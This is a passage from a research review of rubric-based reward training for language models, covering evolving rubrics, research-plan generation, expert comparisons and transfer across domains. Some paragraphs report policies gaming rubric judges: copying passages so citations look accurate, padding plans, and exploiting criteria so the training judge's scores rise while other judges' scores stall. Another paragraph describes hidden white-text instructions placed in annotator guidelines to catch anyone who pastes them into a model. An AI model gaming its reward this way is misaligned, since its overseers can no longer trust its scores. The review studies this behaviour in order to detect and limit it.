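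New criteria can also come from the policy's own answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version at each step. A language model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria, which join the human-written ones for that update. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to help, arguing that the result of training depends mostly on how accurately the reward ranks the best answers, which a rubric written in advance may not separate.

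These are some of the win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge picks the better of two answers, with and without an adjustment for length:

| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus a fixed list for all prompts | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Plus new criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus new criteria, current policy against previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 |
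| Plus new criteria, current policy against original model | 54.0 | 31.5 |

The changing rubric raised the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%, but most of that gain disappears after adjusting for length, as does all of the human-written rubric's large gain over the untrained model. After the adjustment, a fixed list of general requirements did almost as well as the changing rubric, at much lower cost. The changing rubric also raised accuracy from 36.2% to 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with an answer key, but that is only about four more correct answers. Rezaei and colleagues didn't compare the training judge with a reference judge over time, so their results don't show whether new criteria delay over-optimisation.

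In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent with rubrics that changed during training. A model reads several of the agent's answers to the same question, along with its search results, and writes positive and negative criteria. For example, if the agent copies passages word for word to make its citations look accurate, a negative criterion can penalise this from then on. Leaving out the changing criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the difference grew during training. But the new criteria also reward useful facts that the agent has found, so the difference may have little to do with preventing such tricks.

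To limit the number of criteria, Shao and colleagues keep the ones on which the answers' scores differ most. This gives GRPO more to learn from. But when Yang and colleagues gave more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers, the late medical score was 27.0, below the untreated 28.2. They suspect that such criteria are often the ones the policy is learning to game. The 1.2-point difference is well within what two runs of the same method can produce, so it is unclear whether the weighting lowered the score.

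Rewriting a rubric to fit the policy's answers also risks lowering the standard to whatever the policy already does. To guard against this, *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the wording only between stages of training, and accepts a revision only if it keeps the original meaning and brings the judge's verdicts closer to the reference verdicts on held-out cases. For example, a revision might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional differences no longer earns the points.

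They show why such wording matters by altering the answers instead of the judge. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content affected the verdict, but much less than it should have. Because all the answers had already earned credit, some may never have contained the required content, and the figures probably overstate how often the judges would make this mistake on ordinary answers.

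Fan and Yoon therefore also changed how the judge gives credit. The judge scores each criterion on whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. As a further check, a small model has to answer factual questions using only the policy's response. Compared with training against a fixed judge, the whole method raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a medical test with an answer key, but by only 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard.

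## Tests of trained models on new tasks and with human experts

Papers on rubric training often report that a gain "transfers" or "generalises", which can mean four different things. If a model is trained on career questions, the claim could mean that it does better on new career questions, or that it does better on medical ones. It could also mean that the model's score is still higher when a different judge or an answer key does the grading, or that people who want to change careers find its answers more useful.

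A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Lumer and colleagues optimised a research agent, which then did better on unseen topics, but they did little testing with another company's judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model scored higher on HealthBench than the original model, but judges without a rubric preferred the original's answers on that benchmark. Yang and colleagues tested rubric dropout on benchmarks outside the training data, but only in the two subjects used for training.

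### Training a model to write research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reports results on all four questions. Their model reads a research goal with its constraints and writes a plan that a researcher could follow. Carrying out every plan would be slow and expensive, so they took their rubrics from published papers, whose authors had already found one way to reach the goal.

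Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and wrote up to three goals, each with 15 rubric items and a summary of the paper's own solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each rubric to ten items and picked the best goal from each paper. One goal is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation of software tools that language models use. Some of its rubric items repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as working without human help, while others add requirements the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising. The machine-learning set had 6,872 training goals and 685 test goals, all from different papers.

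The training judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B. It was given the rubric and the paper's solution, but the policy was not. For each item, the judge listed any of seven general faults it found in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness, weak justification or unnecessary cost. An item counted as met only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of items met, with 1 subtracted if the plan broke the required format or exceeded 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments.

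Even with the limit, the policy over-optimised. The frozen copy's score kept rising, but after about 120 steps the score from Claude Sonnet 4 stopped rising with it. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail. Claude's ratings of the plans' efficiency in cost and effort also fell, while the training judge's ratings rose. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

### What the experts preferred

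Twenty-five machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 test goals. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes per assessment, and saw them labelled only as A and B. The researchers had caught an annotator using a language model in a pilot, so they hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to expose anyone who pasted the guidelines into a model.

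The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of assessments, with a margin of 5.3 points. Its average score was 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original. The trained model did not win on every quality:

| Quality | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
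| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that rubric training can produce an improvement that people notice. The low feasibility score matches Claude's criticism about cost. Efficiency was one of the seven criteria the training judge had to check, so the problem was how the judge applied that criterion, not that it was missing.

All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan on 31 of them. This is close to what we would expect if each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model on every goal, in which case they would agree on about 37 goals and prefer the trained model on 34. The experts therefore favoured the trained model on average, but showed little sign of agreeing about which goals it handled better. Nobody ran the experiments, so the experts judged only the written plans.

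The experts gave the rubric items an average of 4.3 out of 5 for importance and rated 84% of them as at least likely to be necessary for a good plan. The guidelines didn't include a question about what the rubric had left out, so these ratings are evidence that the items are relevant, but not that the rubric is complete.

### Other judges and other research fields

Goel and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade plans with the rubrics. The table shows how much training raised the share of rubric items met on the machine-learning goals, in percentage points. All four models were trained using the Qwen3-30B judge.

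| Starting model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.9 | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 19.5 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.1 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

Scores improved under every judge, but the gain was always smallest under GPT-5, partly because GPT-5 passed fewer items from the start. Claude's figures are the least independent because Claude also filtered the rubrics and determined when training stopped.

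GPT-5 matched the experts best, preferring the same plan as their majority on 75% of goals (kappa 0.44), compared with 74% for Gemini (kappa 0.27) and 50% for Claude (kappa 0.08). But if no expert scored a tie, the published totals imply that the majority preferred the trained model's plan on about 81 of the 100 goals, so always choosing that plan would have matched the majority more often than GPT-5 did.

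To test transfer between fields, Goel and colleagues trained separate models on machine-learning papers, medical papers and arXiv preprints in eight quantitative subjects. These are the average shares of rubric items met under the three judges:

| Training data | Machine-learning goals | arXiv goals | Medical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 27.3 | 39.6 |
| Machine learning | 31.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
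| arXiv | – | 30.6 | 40.9 |
| Medical | 29.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 |

(The published scores of the arXiv model on machine-learning goals are identical to its scores on arXiv goals, probably by mistake, so the table omits them.)

Medical training carried over well to machine-learning goals, where it produced about 70% of the gain that machine-learning training did. The machine-learning model gained only 1.6 points on medical goals, and Gemini's scores showed no gain. The medical model also beat the arXiv model on arXiv goals. Goel and colleagues suspect that preprints make poorer training data because they haven't passed peer review. But the medical model trained for 140 steps and the other two for 100, which could also explain some of its advantage.

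The results outside machine learning look weaker when the judges compare plans without the rubrics. Claude preferred the trained model's plan on 29% of arXiv goals and 29% of medical goals, even though the rubric scores it gave those models rose after training. GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the trained models' plans on 56% to 69% of goals. Claude may be wrong here too, since it agreed so poorly with the experts on machine learning. But no experts compared the arXiv or medical plans, so the evidence that the method improves medical research plans comes entirely from language models.

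### What three earlier studies tested

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained the medical model on single questions averaging 45 words and tested it on HealthBench's conversations. The test used a new format and new rubrics, but the same subject and judge. They also chose the science training questions to match the categories of GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, so the 7% gain there is also within one domain.

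The advantage over training on plain scores shrank when the judge giving those scores had seen a reference answer. It also depended on which judge was used in training. In a further comparison on medical questions, rubrics beat plain scores by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and by 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Gunjal and colleagues didn't have people grade the trained models, and they didn't test whether the models' other abilities had declined.

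*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) covers more kinds of request. A large Qwen model wrote checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat, based on ways sample answers could fail. It then scored pairs of answers against the checklists, with small programs helping to check requirements such as word counts. A smaller Qwen model was trained to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The table compares this with training on Skywork, a reward model that gives each answer a single score.

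| Benchmark | Before | Checklists | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict scoring | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two test general conversation. Training with checklists didn't lower any of these scores, while Skywork improved conversation more but worsened instruction-following. IFEval, the only benchmark graded purely by programs, changed the least. Its score barely moved under strict scoring and rose by 2.3 points when small formatting differences didn't count. Checklist training was less reliable on a model without earlier instruction training. That model's Arena-Hard score, adjusted for style, fell from 24.1 to 21.6.

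Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained Rubicon from Qwen3-30B-A3B with over 10,000 rubrics but only about 5,000 examples. Its average on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. Only its IFEval score fell, from 83.6 to 81.7.

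Rubicon's developers had noticed a "seesaw effect" in which training on strict instructions and creative tasks together often lowered overall performance. They trained on the two in separate stages to prevent this, but the IFEval result suggests that some conflict remained. Weng, Hu and colleagues tested Rubicon themselves in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026). They also found lower scores on IFEval and the related IFBench, but a higher score on Arena-Hard.

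The decline isn't inevitable. Weng and colleagues trained the same starting model using rubric scores, an overall score and programs that check explicit constraints together. Its IFEval score rose from 85.4 to 87.5, and its Arena-Hard score from 30.6 to 38.5. Part of the IFEval gain may come from training on similar checks, since IFEval also uses programs to check explicit constraints.

Rubicon's mathematics results are a better test of performance in a new domain, because Huang and colleagues didn't design their rubrics for mathematics. Rubicon's score rose by 4.1 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 0.8 points on the 2025 AIME. Each has 30 problems, so 4.1 points is little more than one problem. The results suggest that training didn't reduce the model's mathematical ability, but they are weak evidence that training with rubrics for writing improves it.

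### Training in one subject and testing in another

Two studies from 2026 found gains on tasks further from the training data. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained three models on general chat from WildChat and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, where GPT-4.1 applied the physicians' criteria. Their average scores across five aspects of the answers rose by about two to three points, a relative gain of 6% to 10%. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), trained a model with rubrics drawn from scientific documents that only the judge could see. Scores rose most on GPQA, which also covers science, and less on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. All three benchmarks have answer keys, so a lenient judge can't account for these gains.

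Transfer can fail even within one subject. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO on 1,000 science prompts did no better than the untrained model on ResearchQA. The rubrics were still useful, since the model improved when it learned to imitate a version of itself that could read them.

An average can also hide losses. In *Writer-R1* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one model's overall writing score by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score for academic and engineering writing fell from 0.78 to 0.74. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* reports that its first stage of training favoured reasoning at the expense of agent tasks. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained on medicine raised its average over seven benchmarks, but its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions,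 fell and its medical answers became far less appropriate.

Many experiments aren't set up to detect this. *RubricHub* (2026) covers science, writing, medicine, chat and instruction-following, but trains a separate policy for each. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), where the policy acts as its own training judge, uses only HealthBench.

### Whether a fitted judge works on other tasks

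A judge fitted to one kind of task may also grade another kind badly. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the internal activity of a small language model to predict whether an answer meets a criterion. On medical criteria, a probe fitted only to science criteria reached a macro-F1 of 0.718, which was better than guessing (about 0.5) but worse than a probe fitted to medical criteria.

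The science probe kept some of its ability, but the transfer was fairly easy because Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write both sets of criteria from nearly identical instructions. Moving a judge from science questions to agents' transcripts would be a much larger change.

The science probe also worked as a judge for training. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the probe's scores raised the model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 33.5% to 38.8%, or about ten more correct answers out of 198. GPQA-Diamond is again a science test.

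The accuracy of judges that haven't been fitted also varies between tasks. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, the judge in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* was right on 90% of ordinary chat pairs but only 71% of safety pairs. Skywork was right on 93% of the safety pairs. A team that used this checklist judge to train a model on general requests would therefore need to check safety separately. However, RewardBench doesn't predict training results well. Skywork also scored higher than the checklist judge in the other categories, but training on its scores lowered results on IFEval and FollowBench.

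### Which questions each study answers

The table sorts these results by the four questions. A dash marks a question that none of the results above address. Only the study by Goel and colleagues has an entry for human readers, but it also cites *MENLO* (2025), on native-sounding writing in 47 languages, as evidence that people notice improvements from training with rubric judges.

| Study | New prompts, same domain | New domain | New judge or answer key | Human readers |
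|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Better | Better, but only slightly from machine learning to medicine | Better with rubrics (Claude also chose checkpoints), mixed without | Preferred in 70% of assessments |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Better (same judge in training and on HealthBench) | – | Better on GPQA-Diamond | – |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* | Better on five benchmarks | – | Slightly better on IFEval | – |
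| Huang and colleagues | Better on six of seven benchmarks | Slightly better in mathematics | Worse on IFEval, slightly better on AIME | – |
| Weng and colleagues | Better | – | Better on IFEval (similar checks in training) | – |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | – | Better in medicine | – | – |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | – | Better in mathematics, less than in science | Better on three benchmarks | – |
| *Rubrics as Privileged Information* | No better | – | – | – |
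| *Small Language Models as Judges* | Better | – | Better on GPQA-Diamond | – |
| *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Better (policy was its own training judge) | – | – | – |
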